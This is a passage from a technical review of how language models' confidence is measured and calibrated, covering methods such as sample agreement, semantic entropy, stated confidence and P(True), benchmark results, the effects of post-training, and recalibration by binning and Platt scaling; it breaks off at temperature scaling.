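P(s given x) = P(s₁ given x) × P(s₂ given x, s₁) × … × P(s_N given x, s₁ … s_N₋₁)

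Here x is the question and s₁ to s_N are the tokens of the reply. The reply "It is Canberra" has a probability of 0.30 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.24. The model already computes the token probabilities as it writes, so the method needs no extra computation from the model.

The product shrinks with every token that isn't certain, so a long reply looks doubtful merely because it is long. The *length-normalised* form takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead:

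exp[(1/N) Σ log P(sᵢ given x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)]

This raises "It is Canberra" to 0.62, well above plain "Canberra", because the word "is", of which the model is certain, counts as much as the name of the city. It also raises the wrong reply "It is Sydney" from 0.06 to 0.39. The five values now add up to 1.71, so they are no longer probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the normalised form in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that it has little theoretical justification. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty* that using it amounts to assuming that longer replies are no more uncertain than short ones, which may be false for trivia questions, where the expected answer is short.

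Neither form accounts for paraphrase. The model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.70 but splits it between two wordings, as it might split the probability of Paris between "Paris" and "It is Paris". The sequence probability is therefore 0.46 or 0.24, depending on which wording the model writes. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.70, but a sentence-length answer has too many wordings to list.

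Lettered options remove this problem because the model only has to choose "(A)" or "(B)". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got well-calibrated probabilities this way from Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. But calibration got much worse when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

### Sample agreement

Sampling estimates the total probability of an answer across all its wordings without listing them. For *sample agreement*, the evaluator asks the model the same question about 20 times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and uses each answer's share of the replies as the confidence in that answer. A typical batch from the example would contain nine replies of "Canberra", five of "It is Canberra", four of "Sydney", one of "It is Sydney" and one of "Melbourne". The confidence in Canberra is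 then 14/20, or 0.70. With only 20 replies, the standard error is about 0.10, so another batch could easily give 0.6 or 0.8.

The share also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises Canberra's expected share from 0.70 to 0.87 although the model is unchanged.

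Grouping needs a rule for when two replies mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues group two replies if each implies the other, given the question, and use a small language model to check this. Each new reply is compared with only one member of each existing group, rather than with every earlier reply. On TriviaQA, the small model's judgments matched hand labels 92.7% of the time. A rule this strict can separate answers that a reader would accept as the same. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model being tested gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one reply and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method wrongly treated this as uncertainty.

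Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why these shares would match accuracy. Suppose that on some questions a model assigns 70% probability to its most likely answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its training loss by moving some probability away from that answer. They argue that ordinary training on text will make this adjustment if the model can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer.

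The test used 50 sampled replies per question, on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. The explanation for base models' calibration doesn't cover training that rewards preferred replies, because such training does not penalize a mismatch between the share of replies that give an answer and that answer's accuracy in the same way. An evaluator therefore has to check for each model whether sample agreement is calibrated.

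It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model had firmly learned that the capital is Sydney, all 20 replies would agree and the confidence would be 1. On questions with several right answers, such as the one about John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, the method gives too low a confidence because correct replies can differ.

### Semantic entropy

Sample agreement measures the size of one group and ignores how the other replies are spread. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, uses the whole distribution of meanings:

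semantic entropy = −Σ P(m) log P(m), summed over the meanings m

Semantic entropy is 0 if every reply has the same meaning, and it rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. For example, if a model's replies name three cities with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.75, using natural logarithms. If the five wordings of those replies were not grouped by meaning, the entropy would be 1.33, and almost half of it would come from differences in phrasing.

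Farquhar and colleagues compute P(m) in two ways. The standard version sums the length-normalised probabilities of the replies in each group and rescales the totals to add up to 1. The *discrete* version counts the replies in each group, as sample agreement does, and performed about as well. The standard version had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over ungrouped wordings. These averages cover 30 combinations of model and dataset, with ten replies per question from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023.

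These figures measure discrimination. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so it can't be calibrated until someone fits a function that converts it into one. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to find *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It misses consistent errors for the same reason that sample agreement does.

### Stated confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. The model might write "Canberra, 95%". This adds only a few tokens and works with any model that follows instructions. But the number is generated text like the rest of the reply. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that it may reflect patterns in the training data, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning, rather than a calibrated internal probability.

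Small changes to the request can affect calibration. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked GPT-3.5 for one, two or four guesses, each with a probability, and kept the guess with the highest probability. In the example, the model might write "Canberra 75%, Sydney 20%, Melbourne 4%, Perth 1%". On SciQ, ECE was 0.234 with one guess, 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. They compare this with the finding that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. However, the confidences were hardly better at picking out the right answers, as the area under the accuracy-coverage curve rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. The extra guesses therefore mainly lowered the confidences to a more realistic level.

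Tian and colleagues also had the model reason step by step and answer, then state its confidence in a second message. This gave an ECE of 0.323, worse than asking for everything at once. The same two-message request without reasoning gave 0.340, so the separate message seems to have caused the higher error. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. On questions with one right answer, its accuracy was 0.48, and its average stated confidence was 0.95 in the same reply as the answer but 0.64 in a second reply. The best way to ask may depend on the model.

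The request can also offer phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", but someone then has to decide what number each phrase stands for. When Tian and colleagues took these numbers from a survey of 123 people, ECE on SciQ was 0.166. It fell to 0.064 when they instead used each phrase's measured accuracy on other questions.

Stated confidences cluster on a few high, round values. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose among ten ranges of probability, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put over 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two. In a test by Michael and colleagues, models estimated how long a person of a given age and sex would live and how likely the estimate was to fall within a certain range. Chat models rounded 91% of their confidences to a multiple of 5%, and reasoning models 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 18% of the time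 and GPT-4o always did. Two answers that both get "95%" can't be ranked by confidence, even if their chances of being right differ widely. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), clustering also makes better confidence harder to train, because a model that hardly ever writes other values gets little chance to learn when to use them.

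### P(True)

To get *P(True)*, the evaluator shows the model the question with a proposed answer and reads the probability of the token that stands for "True". This takes one short extra query, and it avoids the paraphrase problem because the second reply is a single token. The values for competing answers can add up to more than 1, such as 0.85 for "Canberra" and 0.30 for "Sydney", even though only one city can be the capital. This happens because each value comes from a separate query and nothing constrains their sum.

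A model has more difficulty judging its own answers than answers that people wrote, because it already rates its own wrong answers as probable. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding 20 graded examples helped, mainly with calibration. Listing five of the model's sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the judgments on short answers, but helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to maths problems.

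In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, listing other candidate answers improved the discrimination of P(True) for Llama 3.1 70B, raising AUROC from 0.73 to 0.76. But it worsened calibration by raising average confidence from 0.79 to 0.88, further above the accuracy of 0.48.

### Activation probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. A common choice is logistic regression:

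confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at one token, usually the last, and w and b are weights fitted on graded answers. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but it depends on the kinds of questions it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues fitted probes on 400 questions per dataset and got an average AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy. The probes did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

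Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness in a method similar to the probe, in which they added an output to the model and trained the whole model with it. The output, called *P(IK)* for "I know", estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share of correct ones as the target. In the example, where Canberra has a probability of 0.70, the target would be about 0.70. After training on TriviaQA, the output had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion test. Adding training data from story completion and other tasks raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853.

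### Uncertainty about the question and confidence in the answer

P(IK) and semantic entropy are question-level values. P(IK) requires no answer, and semantic entropy is the same whichever answer the system finally gives. Semantic entropy is 0.75 whether the model replies "Sydney" or "Canberra". Sample agreement is an answer-level value, with 0.25 for "Sydney" and 0.70 for "Canberra". A system can use a question-level value to decide whether a question needs a search or a human expert, but a reader deciding whether to believe "Sydney" needs an answer-level one. The difference is easy to miss in tests because evaluators usually grade the model's most likely answer, for which the two kinds of value tend to be correlated.

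Some methods can't be used with many commercial systems because their providers rarely expose activations. Leading closed reasoning models generally don't provide token probabilities either, according to Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but became available later. Without token probabilities, an evaluator can estimate P(True) by asking the model several times and counting how often it answers "True". In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 70B, using this estimate instead of token probabilities lowered AUROC from 0.73 to 0.68.

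The last two columns of the table give their results for that model on questions with one right answer.

| Method | Value describes | Access needed | Extra cost | Average confidence (accuracy 0.48) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (perplexity) | Answer | Token probabilities | None | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Sample agreement | Answer | Replies only | Often 10 to 50 replies, plus grouping | 0.51 | 0.80 |
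| Semantic entropy | Question | Token probabilities, or replies only for the discrete version | Same as sample agreement | Not a probability | 0.79 |
| Stated confidence | Answer | Replies only | A few tokens | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | Answer | Token probabilities | One short query | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Activation probe | Either, depending on the token it reads | Activations | Graded answers for training | Not tested | Not tested |

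Perplexity, a score based on the probabilities of an answer's tokens, ranked short factual answers as well as sample agreement did, and it needed only one reply instead of several. But its average was 30 points above accuracy, while the average for sample agreement was only 3 points above.

### Long reasoning and stated confidence

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base models. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better on ECE, the Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Their accuracies were 73% and 72%, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap in ECE.

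To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of what R1-Distill-Qwen had written and asked it again for its answer and confidence. Removing the passage where it assessed its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Removing the passages where it explored alternatives or went back on earlier steps raised ECE to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning at all (0.150). Considering rival answers seems to help more than reflecting on confidence, which fits the benefit Tian and colleagues found from asking for several guesses.

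Making a model reason for longer often seems to worsen its calibration. Mei and colleagues tested reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found that they became more overconfident with more reasoning, especially on questions they got wrong. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), the overconfidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements from climate reports grew from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as its limit on reasoning rose from 0 to 384 tokens. That experiment compared the model's confidence with that of scientific experts, so it doesn't directly measure how often the model was right. Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models think for longer by adding the word "Wait" and found no reliable improvement in calibration.

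Other results look more favourable to long reasoning. On tasks with many solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that models with long reasoning became less confident as the tasks got harder, while models with short reasoning stayed confident. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. But comparing different questions can't show the effect of length, because hard questions probably produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. In small models, ECE rose modestly once the reasoning passed 10,000 tokens, but in DeepSeek-R1 it stayed lower.

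The evidence therefore favours models trained to explore alternatives, but gives little reason to expect that allowing them more reasoning will improve the calibration of their stated confidence. Asking for a critical review of the reasoning does not reliably help either. When Mei and colleagues gave models the earlier reasoning and asked them to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

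### Long answers

Multiplying token probabilities fails on long answers because the product shrinks with length. If each of 500 tokens has probability 0.99, the product is 0.007, whether or not the conclusion is right. The length-normalised value is 0.99, which is no more informative if most of the tokens are routine wording.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* tested confidence measures on 685,000 long responses to science and maths questions, from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Responses averaged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science. A version of sequence probability that allows for alternative tokens that don't change the meaning was still near zero for nearly every response. P(True) was often near 1 whether the answer was right or wrong, because instruction tuning had pushed many models' token probabilities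 to extremes. Stated confidence was mostly high and uninformative, though somewhat better in reasoning models such as gpt-oss.

Only sample agreement on the final answer, with ten responses per prompt, was well calibrated across models and datasets. Nakkiran and colleagues found that sample agreement was underconfident when their base models reasoned through maths word problems, because the most common answer was almost always right but often had a share well below 1. They expected poor calibration here because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the larger benchmark's summary comparison uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can stay high even when every confidence is too low. Sample agreement is probably the best of these methods for ranking long answers,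 but its values may still need correcting.

All these tests used responses that end in an option or a number, which makes them easy to group. A biography has no final answer to compare, and two accurate ones may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims about 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions. This gave a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking whether the claim was likely to be true, but checking each claim took several questions and many extra replies.

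## How well calibrated models are on questions with one answer

Questions with one accepted answer are the easiest to grade, so most calibration measurements use them. Published calibration errors range from under 0.01 to almost 0.9. Differences in models, dates and methods explain some of this range, but much of it comes from question difficulty, because a model's confidence usually changes far less than its accuracy as questions get harder.

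### Results from 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues tested T5, BART and GPT-2 both as released and after further training on question-answering datasets. After that training, a 3-billion-parameter T5 answered 77% of the questions correctly on a group of ordinary multiple-choice tests, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.095. On the harder exam questions now known as MMLU, which cover 57 subjects, its accuracy was 44% and its ECE was 0.222. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, for example, it gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00. An 11-billion-parameter version did better on both groups of tests, with ECEs of 0.067 and 0.175.

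These ECEs cover the confidence in every option, so they are smaller than ECEs for the chosen answer alone. Suppose a model always gives one of four options a probability of 1 and the others 0, and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence in the chosen option is 0.30 too high. Each rejected option is correct 10% of the time, so the model's confidence in it is 0.10 too low. The average gap over all four options is 0.15, half the gap for the answer a user would see.

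In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found much better calibration in Anthropic's base models, using questions with lettered answer options from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Calibration improved as the models grew from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, and again when the prompt included five worked examples. The researchers noticed no correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks.

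They also briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies that people prefer. These models looked very badly calibrated. Flattening their probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests, so the training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme.

GPT-4 (2023) also became less well calibrated after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. On part of MMLU, its ECE over all options rose from 0.007 to 0.074. It was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), the answers to US medical licensing questions that GPT-4 gave with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

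If post-training distorts a model's probabilities, it may be better to ask the model how sure it is. Tian and colleagues tried this in 2023 on chat models tuned with human feedback, using TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They found that stated confidence often had half the ECE of the models' own probabilities. Most providers didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers per question, which means they were comparing stated confidence with sample agreement. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, then of sample agreement, when the model made a single guess.

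| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204 | 0.409, 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.266, 0.196 | 0.405, 0.386 |

Stated confidence halved the calibration error on TriviaQA for three of these four models. It helped much less on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and it slightly increased the error for Claude 2 on SciQ. Asking for four guesses produced the large gains on those two tests, lowering GPT-4's ECE to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. All of these models are now several generations old.

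### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues provide a broader and more recent comparison. After preregistering their plan, they asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The table shows stated confidence followed by accuracy, in percent, for four of the models.

| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
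|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading passages | 79, 93 | 83, 99 | 76, 98 | 93, 99 |
| SciQ science questions | 92, 97 | 92, 97 | 83, 98 | 95, 98 |
| BoolQ true-or-false trivia | 93, 85 | 92, 84 | 83, 86 | 99, 85 |
| LifeEval lifespan estimates | 60, 55 | 50, 54 | 54, 54 | 53, 54 |
| HaluEval, judging supplied answers | 76, 52 | 96, 52 | 54, 52 | 60, 52 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 86, 36 | 71, 45 | 82, 97 | 98, 97 |

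All four models were underconfident on the two easiest sets. The logic puzzles were easy for o3 but hard for GPT-4o, which got barely a third as many right yet was slightly more confident. This comparison uses only 86 puzzles, because the researchers removed questions that at least one model had failed to answer in a readable form.

Such sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Given a person's sex and the age already reached, the model states how likely its estimate of the age at death is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual chance from US life tables. For an estimate k and a margin of r years, it is

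p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, for i from k − r to k + r.

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, given the age they have already reached, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The accuracy is a calculated probability, so it isn't affected by random variation in a small sample of deaths.

With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, and their estimates had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the chance was 92.0%. The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest version and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest. Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect* and have observed it in people since the 1970s.

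### Why confidence that varies too little produces this pattern

The hard-easy effect doesn't require a special tendency to boast about hard questions. Let a be the accuracy on questions of one difficulty, ā the accuracy on all questions, and c̄ the average confidence. If confidence rises by b points for each point of accuracy, then

overconfidence = (c̄ − ā) − (1 − b)(a − ā).

The first term is the overall bias. The second term produces a hard-easy effect whenever b is less than 1, even if the overall bias is zero. In LifeEval, going from the smallest margin to the largest raised accuracy by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3, so b was about 0.56. If confidence rises linearly with accuracy between those two results, overconfidence turns into underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%.

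Even a perfectly calibrated model can show the effect if it can't tell hard questions from easy ones. The best it can do is give them all the same confidence, which is too high for the hard questions and too low for the easy ones. In the example from Manggala and colleagues, that confidence is 0.8 for both topics.

That explanation may account for much of the pattern on trivia, where a model often can't tell that a question is a trap. It fits LifeEval poorly because each question includes the margin. Guessing an age at death to within a year is clearly much harder than guessing it to within 20, so a b of 0.56 reflects a failure to use information given in the question.

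Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rose as questions got harder. On their scale, 0 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy did, and 1 means that confidence didn't change. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, with an average confidence of about 80%. The two groups estimated lifespan about equally well, with average chances of 54.2% and 52.8%, but the ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

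Memory explains part of this advantage. An automated judge found strong evidence that the model had used specific values from the life tables in 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. It found such evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 replies and in none of GPT-4o's. On the replies with no sign of memorised values, Claude, also a reasoning model, was still better calibrated than GPT-4o, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.084.

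The overall bias of nine points in this study depends on the mix of questions. With more reading passages and fewer logic puzzles, the same models would have looked better calibrated, or even underconfident.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the harder benchmarks, has 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. The model gives its confidence with each answer, and the score is the root-mean-square calibration error, in percentage points.

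The table's August 2025 figures come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), and Scale AI had them on its leaderboard by 7 August 2025. The February 2026 figures are Scale AI's from 18 February, which the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces. The last column shows the error that a model with the same accuracy would get by always reporting 100% confidence.

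| Model | Date of figure | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | August 2025 | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 21.6 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
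| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |

The calibration error fell from 89 for GPT-4o to around 50 for the best models in the table. But an overconfident model's error also falls when it answers more questions correctly with the same confidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both have an error of 50. GPT-5's error would have been 25 points higher if it had always claimed to be certain, but Gemini's would have been only 4 points higher, so higher accuracy accounts for nearly all of Gemini's improvement on GPT-4o.

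Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. On the August 2025 leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), one model had an accuracy of 20.3% and a calibration error of 34, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more accurate but had an error of 72. By late 2026, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon with an accuracy of 53.2% on Diamond, a later version of the exam, but readers can't infer from accuracy alone whether the model's calibration has improved.

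As with SimpleQA, the way the questions were chosen makes models look more overconfident. Contributors' questions went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed them or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.6 in each answer and gets 400 wrong. If an exam keeps only those 400 and the model repeats its answers, its accuracy drops to 0 while its confidence stays at 0.6. Its calibration error is now 60 points, although the model hasn't changed. A different model will get some of the 400 right, so the filter affects it less. Part of the improvement in calibration since GPT-4o may therefore come from newer models having less in common with the models used to select the questions.

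The filter only partly excuses errors this large. The questions are visibly specialised (one asks how many tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports), and a model could learn to lower its confidence on such questions. Wrong answers in the answer key also inflate the error. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so this would affect at most about 5% of all questions, far too few to explain an error of 50 points.

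The same models' calibration can look very different on other tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on ConfidenceBench, which means its root-mean-square error on the same bins was at most 0.26. On Humanity's Last Exam, its root-mean-square error was 0.46. Most of the difference must therefore come from the questions and the test conditions rather than the choice of error measure.

### Size, answer options and question type

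Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, compared nine models on SimpleQA, TriviaQA and FaVIQ, a set of questions of intermediate difficulty. Each model first answered freely and stated its confidence. It then answered the same questions as multiple choice, with the right answer listed among three plausible wrong ones (distractors) written by GPT-4o-mini. The options were meant to make the model consider alternatives, as Tian and colleagues did by asking for several guesses.

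The options greatly reduced ECE on SimpleQA. In the table, the "highest possible" confidence is accuracy plus ECE, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE. Average confidence equals this maximum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Model on SimpleQA | Answer format | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Free | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
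| Llama 3 8B | Four options | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B | Free | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 70B | Four options | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | Free | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | Four options | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 38 points when it could see the options, and its confidence probably fell by only a few points. Its calibration improved mainly because its accuracy rose closer to its confidence. The options always included the right answer, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The experiment therefore can't show that thinking about alternatives makes a model more cautious. The prompt may also have encouraged high confidence ratings, since the ratings in its examples were 81 to 91 out of 100 for well-known facts.

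On the easy TriviaQA questions, the options slightly raised GPT-4o's ECE, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suspects that seeing the options inflated its confidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. Confidence can't go above 1, so with an accuracy of 0.955, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.045 to the ECE. At least 0.038 must come from underconfidence, as the hard-easy effect would predict.

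On TriviaQA, Llama 3 70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.070, compared with 0.221 for the 8B version. The larger model's ECE was thus 15 points lower, and its accuracy was 15 points higher. These figures can be explained more simply by the larger model being more accurate and about as confident as the smaller one than by Chhikara's conclusion that scale mainly improves a model's ability to judge its own certainty.

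Model size may affect calibration more on questions with lettered options, where Jiang and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues both found that it mattered. When confidence was measured by how often sampled short free answers agreed, Nakkiran and colleagues found that size hardly mattered in base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer.

Difficulty also explains most of the difference in calibration between types of question. In free answers to SimpleQA, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.35 for places (44% accuracy), 0.41 for dates (39%), 0.51 for people (29%) and 0.53 for numbers (30%). Accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.8 for every type, so the model seems to have been about as confident about people as about places, although it was right much less often about people.

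### Post-training in newer models

Chhikara also compares models by type of post-training, but these models differ in size, developer and training data too. A fair test needs versions of the same model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. It computes ECE over all four options, using the probabilities each model gives to the option letters.

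Post-training raised ECE in all six pairs. The increase was smallest for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, and largest for Gemma 3 4B, from 0.062 to 0.421. On average, ECE rose by 13 points when the instruction-tuned model got the same plain prompt as the base model, and by another 3 when the prompt used the chat format, so the training itself was the main cause. Accuracy also rose, by about 5 points in total.

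The chat format also distorts stated confidence. Models' confidence in the same answer was 18 points higher on average when the researchers presented it as the model's own rather than the user's. This may have contributed to the overconfidence on HaluEval, where the prompt told the models that they had written the supplied answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to narrow down which part of post-training is responsible for miscalibration. The base version and one trained to imitate good replies were fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained on preferences between replies was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the result fits their explanation of why base models are calibrated, which doesn't extend to preference training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that grading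 may add to the problem, because most benchmarks reward guessing by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen3. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions at every size tested and with each of three ways of obtaining confidence. Two of the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested were also Qwen3, and post-training raised the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter one from 0.043 to 0.242. Model family can't explain this conflict, so it probably comes from differences in the questions, prompts or scoring. For example, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the confidence in rejected options as well as in the chosen one. There is strong evidence that post-training can damage option probabilities, but it doesn't show that an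 assistant is always worse calibrated than its base model.

### People and models on the same questions

Michael and colleagues did not test people, so the resemblance between the models' hard-easy effect and the human one comes from comparing separate experiments with different questions. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) compared people and models directly using *GRACE*, a set of questions that each give a series of increasingly easy clues to a single answer. Teams of people and models competed live to answer as early as possible, and the researchers recorded the timing, accuracy and confidence of 1,749 responses. Others have since used such questions to study confidence over several turns of conversation.

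The people were generally better calibrated than the models, though less accurate. The models' worse calibration therefore can't be because the questions were harder for them. But the people may not have been typical, because a live quiz probably attracts experienced players, who have had more practice than most at judging when they know enough to answer.

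## Correcting confidence by recalibration and training

Developers can correct a model's confidence in two ways. Recalibration adjusts each confidence after the model produces it, while training changes the model itself so that it produces better confidences. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues tried both on their question-answering models and found that both helped. Recalibration takes much less compute, and because it needs only the model's confidences and grades for its answers, it also works on models whose weights are not public.

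### Fitting a correction to graded answers

To recalibrate a model, an evaluator collects its answers and their confidences, grades the answers, and fits a function that converts each confidence into the accuracy observed at that level. The evaluator then applies the function to the confidences of new answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.7, of which 50 are right. It is overconfident by 0.2 at both levels, so its ECE is 0.2.

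*Histogram binning* sorts the answers into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy:

c′ = correct answers in the bin / all answers in the bin

The model's confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.70, and its confidence of 0.7 becomes 0.50. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the error, but it does require many graded answers per bin. With 100 answers in a bin, the standard error of the new value is about 0.05.

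*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve with two numbers, A and B:

c′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × L + B))), where L = log(c / (1 − c))

L is the log-odds of the confidence. The evaluator chooses the A and B that make the observed grades most probable, here A = 0.63 and B = −0.53. The resulting curve gives 0.70 and 0.50, the same values as histogram binning, but it also adjusts confidences that didn't appear among the graded answers. For example, 0.8 becomes 0.58.

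*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, fits only one number, T:

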